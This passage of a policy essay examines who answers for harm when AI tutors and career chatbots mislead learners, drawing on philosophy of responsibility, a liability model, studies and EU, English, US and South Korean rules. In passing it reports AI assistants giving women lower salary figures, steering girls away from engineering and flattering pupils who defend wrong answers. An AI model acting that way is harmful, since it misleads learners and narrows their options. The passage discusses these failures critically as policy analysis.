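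Matthias illustrates this with a candle. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. An operating manual, whether written or understood, gives users control by describing what the device will do. By that standard, the warning "AI can make mistakes" is inadequate, because a learner still can't tell which answer will be wrong.

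### A job seeker, a 13-year-old and a teacher

Suppose an adult job seeker asks a career assistant when applications close. The assistant gives the wrong date, and she misses the deadline. She knew that chatbots make mistakes and could have found the date on the employer's website in a few minutes, so she bears some of the responsibility. The law of contributory negligence can reduce compensation for similar reasons.

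The assistant also suggests to her a salary $6,000 lower than it would have suggested to a man. She has almost no control over this error, because she sees only the answer it gave her. Her share of responsibility can therefore differ greatly between two answers in the same conversation.

A 13-year-old with a school account has much less control. She didn't choose the product, and she may not realise that an ordinary search page opens a chatbot. She also can't easily spot a wrong explanation of a subject she is new to. She has some responsibility if she copies an answer after her teacher has explained why she shouldn't. But she may not foresee that copying will lower her exam marks, since older students in the Turkish maths experiment didn't notice that they had learned less.

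Her parents have what *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) calls *role responsibility*, the duties that come with a position. Parents have to keep their children safe, and teachers have to provide a safe place to learn. People who neglect these duties are open to blame, but what the duties require depends on how much control they have. A parent can ask what a child uses the chatbot for and respond when she seems distressed, but can't change the settings on her school account. A parent who ignores obvious warning signs is much more responsible than one who couldn't see the conversations.

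Suppose a school tells a teacher to supervise thirty AI conversations during a 45-minute lesson. She would have 90 seconds for each if she did nothing else. Software that flags worrying conversations would help, but it would miss some. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, describe an imaginary warning system that predicts which of 1,000 students will fail an exam. It predicts correctly for 93% of them, yet it identifies only 30 of the 50 who fail, and 50 of its 80 warnings are false. If a system for flagging harmful chats performed like this, the teacher would miss two in five harmful chats even if she followed up every alert.

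The teacher can reasonably answer for the task she sets, what she tells pupils about using AI, and how she responds to an alert, but not for every sentence on thirty pupils' screens. If the school expects her to check all of them, it can answer for giving her an impossible job.

### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a bad outcome, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands*. His article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 2014, first published in 1980) discusses decisions that pass through many government offices. Thompson prefers to ask what each person contributed and whether they acted willingly. He thinks two common responses, blaming whoever is in charge and blaming the whole organisation, distort responsibility.

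*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted lights that would have warned the captain. Several people were responsible, but it was difficult to work out how much each was to blame.

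Several people can also contribute to the harm from a false scholarship deadline. A college employee forgets to update a list, the product maker has no check for expired dates, and the student doesn't visit the scholarship's website. Under Thompson's approach, each is responsible for their own part, and the student's mistake doesn't excuse the other two. Moral blame has no fixed total, unlike compensation divided by a court, where the shares must add up to the total loss.

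Thompson's approach depends on evidence about individual decisions, which is a serious weakness when the learner is outside the company. She can describe her own mistake in detail but may never find out who decided not to check for expired dates, so the incomplete record tends to make her look more responsible than she was.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias goes further and claims that sometimes nobody is responsible. In one of his examples, an office lift that learns from traffic patterns leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, so the manufacturer could not have predicted this. Matthias calls this a *responsibility gap* because nobody had enough control over the machine to deserve blame. The same argument could apply to an AI tutor, since nobody writes its replies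 or can predict them exactly.

Matthias points out a problem with relying on experts to check a machine's output, using the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. If every such place had an expert to check the program, nobody would need it. Advice to "check with your counsellor" has the same problem when a student is using a chatbot because she can't get an appointment.

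*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* replies that learning machines don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that a gap wouldn't necessarily be a problem. Developers still have a duty to consider harmful effects in advance, and must take even more care when they can't predict exactly what a system will do. This reply is fairly convincing for AI tutors. A product maker can't predict which answers its tutor will get wrong, but it can foresee that some will be wrong and measure how often. Matthias himself accepts that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without properly warning of the danger.

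*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that the usual replies to Matthias fail for chatbots. We can hold people to what they state as true, but no person has stated what a chatbot generates. The paper concludes that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so we must either deny that chatbots really speak or broaden our idea of responsibility.

Broadening the idea of responsibility to include chatbots would do little for a misled student. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that it makes no sense to hold something responsible if praise, blame and punishment can't affect it. A chatbot has no money to compensate her and no job to lose. Courts have asked which business chose to put the chatbot in front of customers, and haven't needed to settle whether chatbots speak.

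### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the person working most closely with an automated system can protect its reputation in a similar way, by taking the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over it.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They wrongly concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a Los Angeles Times headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. It later emerged that managers had known for weeks about problems with the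 pipe where the trouble began and had kept the reactor running.

If a teacher is supervising thirty chatbot conversations and one of them harms a pupil, the school can point to her supervision, and the company can say that its product was meant for supervised use. Both statements may be true, even though the teacher could never have stopped the harm. A promise of "human oversight" means little unless someone has worked out how many conversations one person can follow and what she can do when one goes wrong.

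One objection is that the person closest to the failure often did make a mistake. Elish accepts this about the operators at Three Mile Island, but argues that blaming them alone hides the decisions that led to their mistake. A stronger objection is that people who never answer for what they do with AI advice have less reason to check it.

### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

Economists often argue that the law should place a loss on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. If 10,000 applicants ask a college's chatbot about a deadline and each spends five minutes checking the answer, they spend about 833 hours in total. An employee who checks the chatbot's dates for an hour every week spends 52 hours a year, so the college can prevent this error with far less work. But an applicant can more easily prevent an error about her own school record, because she knows which exams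 she has passed.

In practice, users and developers can usually both do something to prevent harm from bad advice. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) model this situation mathematically in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, a University of Barcelona working paper. A user asks an AI whether to take a risky step. With probability *p* the AI's information is sound and its advice is right. Otherwise its advice is no better than a coin toss, so overall it is right with probability (1 + *p*)/2. The user can check the advice at a cost *k*, which exposes a hallucination with probability *m*. The developer can spend money to raise *p*, but users can't see whether it has done so.

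If users are liable for the harm, they check exactly as much as they should. But the developer then invests nothing in accuracy, because users can't see the improvement and won't pay more for it. If the developer is liable, it does invest, but users may check too little. For risky decisions, checking can be worthwhile only if

m/k ≥ q(H + d) / (V[q(H + d) − V])

Here *V* is what the user gains from the risky step, *q* the probability that conditions are bad, *H* the harm the step then causes, and *d* the damage to the user's own reputation. The paper illustrates the model with *V* = 4, *q* = 0.3, *H* = 20, *d* = 4 and *k* = 0.2. With these values, checking can be worthwhile only if it catches at least 11% of hallucinations. A student who looks up a deadline will easily exceed that, but a woman trying to tell whether her name has lowered a salary figure will catch almost nothing. Making her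 bear the loss therefore gives her no useful reason to check.

The best rule also depends on how accurate the AI already is. In the same illustration, where a check catches 80% of hallucinations, user liability works better when the AI is right between about 57% and 83% of the time. Above that, developer liability works better, because further improvements in accuracy become worth more than users' checks. These percentages depend entirely on the chosen values, but the general result is that the case for making users bear the loss weakens as the AI becomes more accurate.

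The main version of the model concerns harm to other people, such as a doctor's patients. In education and careers, the person who follows the advice usually suffers the harm herself. De Chiara and colleagues note that if the user bears all the harm, having no liability rule produces the same result as making the user liable. A student who can't sue already has every financial reason to check the advice. Denying her a claim doesn't make her more careful, and it removes the developer's reason to improve the product.

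The model assumes that users correctly judge how accurate the AI is and that both sides can afford to pay for the harm. Neither assumption fits a 13-year-old. The model also implies that a developer may invest less in accuracy when users get better at catching the AI's mistakes, so schools that teach pupils to check AI answers could reduce that investment. These lessons are still worthwhile, but they can't replace pressure on the company.

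De Chiara and colleagues also consider a compromise in which the user is liable unless she has checked the AI's advice. Their model predicts that users would check too much under this rule, sometimes only to shift the blame. A school would create a similar rule if it excused any teacher who had "reviewed" the chats. A teacher might then click through thirty transcripts to leave a record instead of helping a pupil who is stuck.

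### What education research asks of students

Kieser and colleagues assign duties to both developers and users. Developers should collect only the data they need, explain how a system reaches its results, and show how uncertain each result is. Teachers should use a system only for the tasks and pupils it was designed for, and review the study plans it produces. When a system recommends courses, the student should make the final choice.

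That last rule protects a student from a machine that decides for her, but it does little to settle who is responsible for the recommendations. If an assistant leaves every engineering course off a girl's list, she makes the final choice without much control over it. Kieser and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to look for bias and correct it. A company shouldn't be able to defend itself by saying the student decided when it determined her options.

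A study published in September 2026 suggests that researchers are often vague about who should do what. Poudyal (2026), in *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, analysed the titles and abstracts of 366 papers on generative AI in higher education. They mention AI 2,050 times, more than any other actor, and usually describe it as doing something, such as creating or supporting. They mention the companies that develop or provide it 25 times. Poudyal also found 166 statements of obligation, containing words such as "must" or "should", and recorded who was supposed to act:

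| Who has the obligation | Statements |
|---|---|
| Institutions or policy | 37 |
| Nobody named | 33 |
| "Curriculum", "assessment" or similar, standing in for institutions or educators | 30 |
| Educators | 20 |
| Researchers or authors | 18 |
| AI systems, as limits on their use | 12 |
| Students | 6 |
| Providers or developers | 2 |
| Other | 8 |

The six statements about students understate what researchers expect of them. Many papers implicitly make students responsible by presenting checking and critical thinking as skills that students ought to have, and then measuring whether they have them.

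Poudyal's evidence is limited because it comes from abstracts, which leave out most of a paper's argument. Poudyal used simple word rules to identify who was doing what, and no second researcher coded the texts independently. Word counts also can't show how universities actually treat students. Still, only two of the 166 obligations were for providers, which is striking given how much providers control.

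Poudyal proposes matching each party's duties to what it controls. Providers would be responsible for how their systems behave and what they promise in contracts, institutions for what they buy and the support they give staff, and educators for the tasks they set. Students would be responsible for their own judgments once they had enough training to make them. Poudyal also wants researchers to replace phrases such as "verify AI outputs" with instructions that specify who checks what, against which sources and by when. A school could do the same in its AI policy.

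### Controls that work without expert knowledge

A learner is responsible for how she uses a setting only if she can understand and use it. Most students can manage a choice between hints and answers, since any student can tell the two apart. But choosing hints takes self-discipline, and many Tennessee pupils tried to get answers from a tutor designed to give hints. The product maker should therefore make hints the default. A student who switches them off can fairly be held responsible for that choice if someone has explained how it affects her learning.

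Cited sources help students check simple facts. A student can follow a link to an official page and compare two dates without knowing anything about AI. Sources help much less with an explanation of cell division, because she has to understand the subject to judge whether the explanation matches the textbook. They don't help her detect steering, because every university on a skewed list may have an accurate web page.

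An assistant may also store facts and guesses about a learner. Kieser and colleagues argue that students should be able to see and change this record, so they can object when it doesn't describe them or who they want to become. A student needs no expertise to correct "weak at fractions" or to delete a note about her health. But she can't see how a stored detail affects later advice, or whether deleting it made the advice fairer.

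The parental controls that OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT in September 2025 let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off its memory. Parents need no expertise to use these simple settings, but the settings don't help them judge whether chemistry advice, for example, is safe. The controls also don't cover a school account or another chatbot. A parent who uses them limits some of the risk but doesn't take over the company's responsibility for ChatGPT's answers.

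Asking another person may be the most useful safeguard for a learner without expert knowledge, because that person can supply it. *Design Principles and Observable Indicators for AI-Enabled Pedagogical Accompaniment* (Benedetti, 2026) describes Amico, a prototype tried in vocational education in Italy and China. If a student is afraid to admit that she didn't follow a lesson, Amico helps her write a short question and choose a teacher or classmate to ask, then ends the conversation. If there are signs of risk, it interacts with her less and recommends that she talk to a person.

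The evidence for Amico is preliminary. Benedetti, who is also affiliated with a technology company, reports feasibility and perceived usefulness rather than learning gains. The design also depends on a person being there to answer. In the North Carolina case, the alert allegedly went to a counsellor who no longer worked at the school. A school that offers a "talk to a person" button has to make sure somebody receives the message.

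### What 20 women in Afghanistan asked for

For some learners, control over an AI tutor is a matter of physical and social safety. For *Designing Safe and Accountable GenAI as a Learning Companion*, Behmanush, Weber and colleagues (2026) worked with women in Afghanistan, where the authorities have excluded women from formal education. They recruited through a coding school and personal contacts. Of the 140 people who completed a first survey, 56% used generative AI every day. The researchers then randomly chose 20 women, aged 19 to 34, from those who had attended an introductory session.

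The women met on Zoom in five groups of four, for about three hours each. They described how they used AI, responded to four illustrated stories about possible learning assistants, and designed their own. Many saw AI as a replacement for the classmates, mentors and career advisers they had lost. They wanted to practise job interviews and conversations with freelance clients, and to study in sessions of 10 to 15 minutes between household duties.

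The learners' greatest concern was being discovered. Several shared devices with relatives and feared that even a small leak could cause serious trouble. They asked to be able to use the assistant without registering and to delete everything quickly. Ordinary suggestions could also be dangerous. One tool had proposed building a dating app as a programming project, which could cause conflict if a relative saw it. Another had recommended working in an internet café.

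The women also complained of an "illusion of learning". Some realised after heavy use that they had forgotten how to structure a program or find its errors. They had no exams, which might have exposed this earlier. They wanted the assistant to give help gradually and to let them decide when they needed a quick clarification, because their study time was short.

Behmanush and colleagues also measured the women's aspirations before and after the sessions. The average score rose from 31.5 to 34.8, an increase that chance alone would rarely produce. The study had no comparison group, so the rise could reflect three hours in encouraging company rather than anything about AI. The sample was also unusual, since 14 of the 20 women had a background in computer science. The study is better evidence of what these women need than of how well any tool would meet those needs.

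Behmanush and colleagues conclude that accountability in such places must include *exposure control*, or control over what traces remain and what others can learn from them. A delete button lets a woman act on a danger she understands better than any developer does. But it doesn't help her predict that the assistant will suggest a dating app, and it doesn't make her responsible if a relative sees the suggestion before she can delete it. The company still decides what to store and whether deletion works, and the people who punish her for studying are responsible for that punishment.

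If a learner has no account, a product maker can't easily warn her that the advice it gave her last month was wrong, and once a conversation is deleted, she can't use it to support a complaint. A student in London might prefer to keep her records for these reasons. But deletion is clearly the better default for a woman who could be in danger if her family found her records, and a company that offers it shouldn't blame her for the missing record.

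## Rules that apply before any harm occurs

A lawsuit can begin only after someone has been harmed, noticed it and found a party to blame. Many learners never get that far, because skewed advice and weak teaching are hard to notice. Regulation can require a company to test its product, keep records, tell people they are talking to a machine and arrange for human supervision, even if nobody ever complains. An authority can penalise a company for skipping a test without proving that the omission harmed a particular student.

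The drawback is that lawmakers have to decide in advance which products need such rules. So far they have concentrated on AI that grades or selects people, and on chatbots that might endanger children. Ordinary career advice mostly belongs to neither group.

### Which products the EU treats as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, bans a few uses of AI and sets extensive duties for a list of "high-risk" uses. It calls the company that supplies an AI system under its own name a *provider*. For an AI tutor, this is usually the product maker. A student who uses AI for her own homework has no duties under the Act.

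The list is in Annex III. In the amended text, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces, the education entries cover systems intended to:

- "determine access or admission", or assign people to institutions;
- "evaluate learning outcomes, including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process";
- assess "the appropriate level of education that an individual will receive" or can access;
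- detect cheating during tests.

A separate entry covers recruitment and selection for jobs.

The Act required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to explain these categories by 2 February 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out for consultation in May. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that such guidelines don't bind anyone and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will probably follow them. Under the draft, three typical products come out like this:

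| Product | High-risk? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor that only explains | No | Its results count towards a grade or a recognised certificate |
| Tutor that assesses students and chooses their next material | Disputed | Whether it picks an exercise or decides the level of a course |
| Career chatbot that a learner uses alone | No | An employment agency uses it to match people to jobs or training |

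Suppose an AI maths tutor tests a 12-year-old on fractions every week, rates her mastery and selects her next unit. On a plain reading, it is high-risk because it evaluates learning outcomes and uses them to steer her learning. The draft seems to support this reading when it lists recommending remedial modules among the uses of such an evaluation. But it then limits the category to *summative* assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification or closes a formal unit of study. It leaves out *formative* assessment, the continuous feedback that helps a student improve, and specifically excludes tutoring systems and software that adjusts the difficulty of the material.

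The draft's entry on levels of education describes systems that choose a student's "most suitable level of course, programme, or training module". The Commission wants these classified as high-risk because they could misjudge students and damage their long-term prospects. The maker of the fractions tutor could therefore argue that the tutor only adjusts difficulty, while a parent could argue that it chooses her daughter's next module.

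The Commission's narrow reading is sensible for a single exercise, since a bad choice wastes ten minutes. It is much less convincing for a tutor that keeps a student on remedial units all year, because she may then be unprepared for the advanced class even though the tutor never graded her. A better test would be how long the effect lasts and how easily someone can reverse it. The Act already requires the Commission to consider reversibility when it adds uses to the list.

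The product maker can't keep a tutor off the list by having a teacher approve its choices, because under the draft, human involvement doesn't affect whether a use is listed. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, such as those that only do a narrow procedural or preparatory task. But it never exempts a system that profiles people, and a tutor that keeps a running estimate of each pupil's mastery probably does. That estimate also helps the tutor avoid misjudging what a pupil knows, so a well-designed tutor may be less likely to qualify for an exemption than a crude one.

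The Commission's draft excludes several tools from the high-risk list: a platform that recommends degree programmes to school pupils, a university chatbot that answers general questions about admission, and tools that help job seekers improve a CV or find suitable vacancies. The Commission reasons that job seekers start and manage their tools themselves, and that only they see the results. But a system that employment agency staff use to suggest vacancies to job seekers is high-risk, with no exemption. Under this approach, Austria's career chatbot, Berufsinfomat, would probably not be on the list when a job seeker uses it at home, but could be if agency staff used it to decide which vacancies to show a job seeker.

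Advice can narrow a person's options more than this distinction allows for. The draft treats targeted job advertising as high-risk because it determines who finds out about a vacancy. A chatbot that suggests engineering to boys and rarely to girls can have the same effect, and a girl using it controls only what she asks. Under this distinction, most of the steering that researchers have measured in salary, career and university advice would fall outside the Act's high-risk duties.

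### What makers and schools will have to do

The provider of a listed product must manage risks throughout the product's life, check the quality of its data, and document how the system works. The system must be accurate enough for its purpose and designed so that people can supervise it. Before release, the provider must complete a formal check that the product meets these requirements and enter it in an EU database. After release, the provider must keep the logs it controls and correct faults.

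Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* sets out the school's duties. A school must follow the provider's instructions and appoint supervisors who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and enough support. A school would therefore find it hard to defend having one teacher watch thirty conversations at once. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell students when the system helps make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the product endangers students' health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

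Public schools, and private bodies that provide public services, must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use the system. They have to identify which groups it could harm and what they will do if that happens, including how they will handle complaints. If AMS had needed to do this for Berufsinfomat, it would have had to consider in writing whether the system might steer women away from science.

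A school can take on the provider's duties under the Act without meaning to. If teachers use a general chatbot to mark final exams, the school may have changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one, which would make the school the provider. The original company must then help by sharing documents and known weaknesses, unless it has clearly specified, for example in its terms, that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the school could be responsible for documenting a model it can't inspect.

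For most of these duties, a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. Learners receive none of that money and must seek compensation under other laws, such as the revised Product Liability Directive if they are injured.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the July amendment moved the date for the listed uses to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, has until 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that Europe's standards bodies twice missed deadlines for the technical standards companies would use to show compliance. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, and the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025),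 updated that month.

### Two European rules already in force

Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know by the start of the conversation that they are dealing with AI. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) list education among the settings covered, so the rule applies to all three products in the table. It doesn't apply where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably observant person. It also doesn't cover a counsellor who uses AI to draft a reply, reviews it properly and sends it herself, so her student may never know that AI was used.

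The rule is meant to discourage people from relying on AI too much, but it will probably have little effect on a student who opened ChatGPT already knowing it is AI. The rule may be more useful when a child reaches a chatbot through an ordinary search page.

The other rule bans AI that infers students' emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. A tutor that uses a webcam to infer that a pupil is bored would break it. The Commission reads the ban as covering emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so a tutor is generally allowed to infer from typed words that a pupil is frustrated. This means a text tutor can generally detect a pupil's distress, as England expects tutors to do.

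### England's product safety standards

The current version of the Department for Education's *Generative AI*, dated 19 January 2026, sets out product safety standards for AI tools in English schools and colleges. Unlike the EU's high-risk list, it clearly covers AI tutors that only explain, and addresses several failures researchers have found in them.

By default, a product for pupils should start with hints, ask the pupil to attempt a step, and give the final answer or full solution only after a genuine attempt. Switching to a mode that gives full answers more freely should take some effort or a teacher's approval. The product should also report to teachers how often pupils ask it to do the thinking for them.

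GPT Tutor in the Turkish experiment had a similar design. Withholding answers can also put pupils off, as it did in Tennessee. The standards allow exceptions in specific cases, such as reviewing earlier material, but a product maker should still check that its hints don't drive pupils to another website.

**Filtering and monitoring.** Filters must work throughout a conversation, handle different languages, images and misspelled words, and cover a pupil's own phone when she uses her school account. Products should record prompts and replies and alert staff to harmful content or signs that a child is at risk. They should also detect distress from cues such as talk of self-harm, a sudden increase in requests for help or heavy use at night, and always direct the pupil to a person.

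The supplier is also supposed to confirm the contact details of the school's safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection, before switching the product on. A check at the start wouldn't catch a later departure, such as the counsellor's in the North Carolina case. Under the standards, products should also keep the details current, but in practice this depends on the school reporting departures, so a test message every term would be safer.

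**Manipulation.** Products should not flatter pupils, express unjustified confidence or prolong conversations to increase use. They should not mix teaching with advertising or nudge users towards paid options. The rule against flattery is useful for addressing sycophancy in tutors because it makes excessive agreement a product fault even when nobody has been hurt. It would be stronger if it also required testing how tutors respond when pupils defend wrong answers.

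Under the standards, suppliers should test each new version for safety and support their claims with evidence. But none of the standards' headings covers factual accuracy, and they set no maximum error rate. They mention discrimination mainly by referring to existing equality law, so a supplier could follow them without comparing the career advice its product gives to boys and girls.

The government publishes the standards as guidance, and they carry no penalty of their own. Some of the laws they cite do bind companies, including data protection law, the Equality Act and, for some chatbots, the Online Safety Act. Education minister Olivia Bailey nevertheless told Parliament in January 2026 that the standards contain safeguards developers "must meet" (Bailey, 2026, *Schools*), and a Department for Education (2025) training module tells school staff always to follow them.

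A supplier can describe its product as compliant without official approval. In *How our AI tools exceed the DfE’s latest safety standards*, Urquhart makes that case for the tools of Oak National Academy, a publicly funded maker of lesson materials where Urquhart leads work on AI quality. The claim may well be right, but schools have no official certificate to check it against. The standards are most likely to have an effect if schools refuse to buy products that don't meet them, or if courts use them as evidence of what a careful supplier would have done. They do little for a pupil who uses her own ChatGPT account at home.

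### American rules

The United States regulates AI guidance through federal privacy law, state statutes and official advice. The main federal statement on AI in education is a letter that the Department of Education sent to schools and other grant recipients in July 2025. The letter says they may spend federal grants on AI tutoring and on AI tools for college and career planning. It also sets out principles, such as keeping educators in charge and being open with parents, but it doesn't require companies to test the advice their tools give.

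Two federal privacy laws affect who is responsible for a product. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information online from children under 13, so it doesn't protect the 13-year-old girl in the North Carolina case. Amended rules, which companies had to follow by April 2026, generally require separate consent to share a child's data with another company for training AI. The Federal Trade Commission has long let schools consent on parents' behalf for purely educational uses, which makes the school responsible for that choice.

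The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act gives parents the right to see their child's education records, including those a company keeps for the school. Chat transcripts linked to a pupil's school account may count as education records, but that is far from settled. The Supreme Court decided in 2002 that families can't sue over violations of the Act. The Department of Education can withhold funds from the school, but that penalty is so severe that it has little practical use.

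The best-known state chatbot law is California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", meaning systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have and publish a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

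As enacted, SB 243 does not specifically exempt educational tools. It excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, as well as some video game characters and voice assistants. A tutor that can discuss only maths probably falls outside the law because it can't meet a pupil's social needs. A general chatbot that a student uses for both algebra and comfort is much more likely to be covered. The North Carolina family's suit against Google may show how broad the definition is, since the family is applying the law to a search engine feature.

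SB 243 protects a student from a chatbot that becomes too much like a friend. It doesn't cover the quality of the chatbot's advice, so a student who received a wrong deadline or a skewed list of careers would have to rely on other laws.

**State laws on schools.** Several states regulate AI in education directly, in quite different ways:

| State | Rule |
|---|---|
| Ohio | Every public school district had to adopt an AI policy by 1 July 2026 |
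| Tennessee | School boards and public universities must have AI policies |
| Nevada | Public schools may not use AI to do a counsellor's mental health work |
| Illinois | Community colleges may not use AI as the only source of instruction in a course |

Nevada's law usefully separates mental health care from career guidance. A school there can't replace a counsellor with a chatbot for a pupil with depression, but the ban doesn't cover help with choosing courses or universities. The Ohio and Tennessee laws require schools to adopt a written AI policy, which parents can then hold them to. These laws don't guarantee that the policy will require anyone to test an AI tutor.

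**Federal pressure on the states.** In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome rules. He also called in the order for a national law that would override many state rules, but not those on child safety.

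An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself; that takes Congress or a court. The North Carolina family was still relying on SB 243 nearly eleven months after the order was issued. But the order may influence which laws states are willing to pass. It specifically criticised a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, so rules on steering are more exposed to federal challenge than rules on children and self-harm.

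### South Korea's law on student assessment

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is one of the few binding general AI laws outside Europe that mention education. Its "high-impact" uses include assessing students from early childhood to secondary school and making decisions that greatly affect people's rights, such as hiring. Companies that supply such systems must manage risks, be able to explain results and the main criteria behind them as far as technically possible, protect users, arrange human supervision, and keep records of these measures.

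Companies must also tell users in advance when a product relies on generative AI, which would cover both a tutor that gives explanations and a career chatbot. As in Europe, a chatbot that only advises job seekers is probably not high-impact, and it may be unclear whether a tutor that assesses pupils only to pick their next exercise counts as assessing students under the law.

South Korea's rules differ from Europe's mainly in timing and penalties. South Korea's duties already apply, while Europe's are a year away. But South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which a large company could treat as a minor expense, and the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. The law's effect will therefore depend more on whether officials order companies to fix their products and check that they have.

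### Burdens on small companies and the cost of delay

The main argument for introducing rules slowly is that fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. Suppose testing and documenting an AI tutor costs €200,000. A company with 20 million pupils spends one cent per pupil, while a start-up with 20,000 pupils spends €10. Strict rules could therefore leave schools choosing among a few very large suppliers, with whom they have the least bargaining power.

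European lawmakers accepted part of this argument. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, explains that late standards and unfinished national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendment also relaxes companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, partly because it burdened smaller firms. Companies now have to take steps to support that understanding. It is reasonable not to punish a start-up for failing to follow unfinished standards.

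The Act already makes some allowance for small companies. Their maximum fine is the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover, so a start-up with sales of €1 million would face at most €30,000 for breaching most duties. The exemptions also help them, although the law firm Steptoe notes that a company using one must still register its product, with less information than before.

The case against the postponement is that children are already using these products. The postponement lasts 16 months, so a pupil who started secondary school in September 2026 will be in her second year before the duties apply to a system that grades her. *Time for a Pause* (Williamson, Molnar and Boninger, March 2024) warned that once AI becomes part of a school's routine systems, the school may be unable to remove it without dismantling those systems. The dispute over Google Search supports part of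 that warning.

Williamson and colleagues wanted American schools to stop adopting AI until regulators were ready. They also wanted each state to set up an independent body to review every digital teaching product before use and periodically afterwards. Their case for the risk of dependence is more persuasive than their case for a complete pause. Their brief predates the recent trials in which some AI tutors helped students, and a pause in schools would leave pupils using general chatbots at home with less guidance.

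Prior approval also doesn't guarantee quality. South Korea's education ministry reviewed a set of AI textbooks before classes began using them in March 2025. Teachers and parents still complained, and in August parliament took away the books' status as official textbooks, which left publishers that had invested heavily with a much smaller market. An approval body would also have to review a product again whenever its model changed, which could happen several times a year.

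The two sides mostly disagree about when the duties should start. The gap in the rules is larger for career advice, because a chatbot that a learner uses alone is likely to stay outside Europe's high-risk list even after December 2027. The amendment lets makers of any AI system use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This allows the maker of a career chatbot to check for biased steering but doesn't require it.

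A narrower duty would address much of the concern about cost. Regulators could require every company that offers AI career or university guidance to test it for steering and publish the results after each major update. A small company could run a few hundred matched questions in a day, without the full paperwork of the high-risk regime. Regulators could also require AI tutoring companies to report how often their tutors accept a wrong answer when a pupil insists on it. These duties should apply to the largest companies first, since a few general chatbots receive most of the questions.

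## Proving the harm and obtaining a remedy

Rules about testing do not compensate a student whom an AI tool has already misled. To get compensation, she has to produce the conversation, show that the advice was wrong when she received it, show that she would otherwise have acted differently, and put a value on what she lost. She also has to identify someone with a duty to respond. Failing at any of these steps can defeat her claim, and the company holds much of the evidence.

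### Keeping the conversation

The student should save the whole conversation, including her own messages. The company may argue that she provoked the error with a leading question, a point the German court in Hamm left open. Her messages are the best evidence against that argument. She also needs the date, the product's name, and any sources or warnings that came with the answer. Screenshots are easy to fake, so a copy from the company's records is more convincing. In the EU and the UK, people have a right to copies of their personal data, usually within a month.

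That right doesn't help if the company has already deleted the conversation, and students often discover mistakes about admissions late. A student who gets a false entry requirement in October may not learn it was wrong until the following August. By then, a company that kept its logs for only six months, the EU's minimum for high-risk systems, could have erased them.

English courts can partly make up for missing records. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) notes that evidence may be missing because someone destroyed it, tampered with it or never collected it. If a company's failure to keep records caused the uncertainty, a court may draw conclusions against the company or treat the student's evidence more generously, according to A&O Shearman's summary of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement. This is less likely to help if the student deleted the conversation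 herself. APIL, which represents injured people's lawyers, wanted the Taskforce to acknowledge how hard these claims will be for vulnerable people.

### Which model gave the answer

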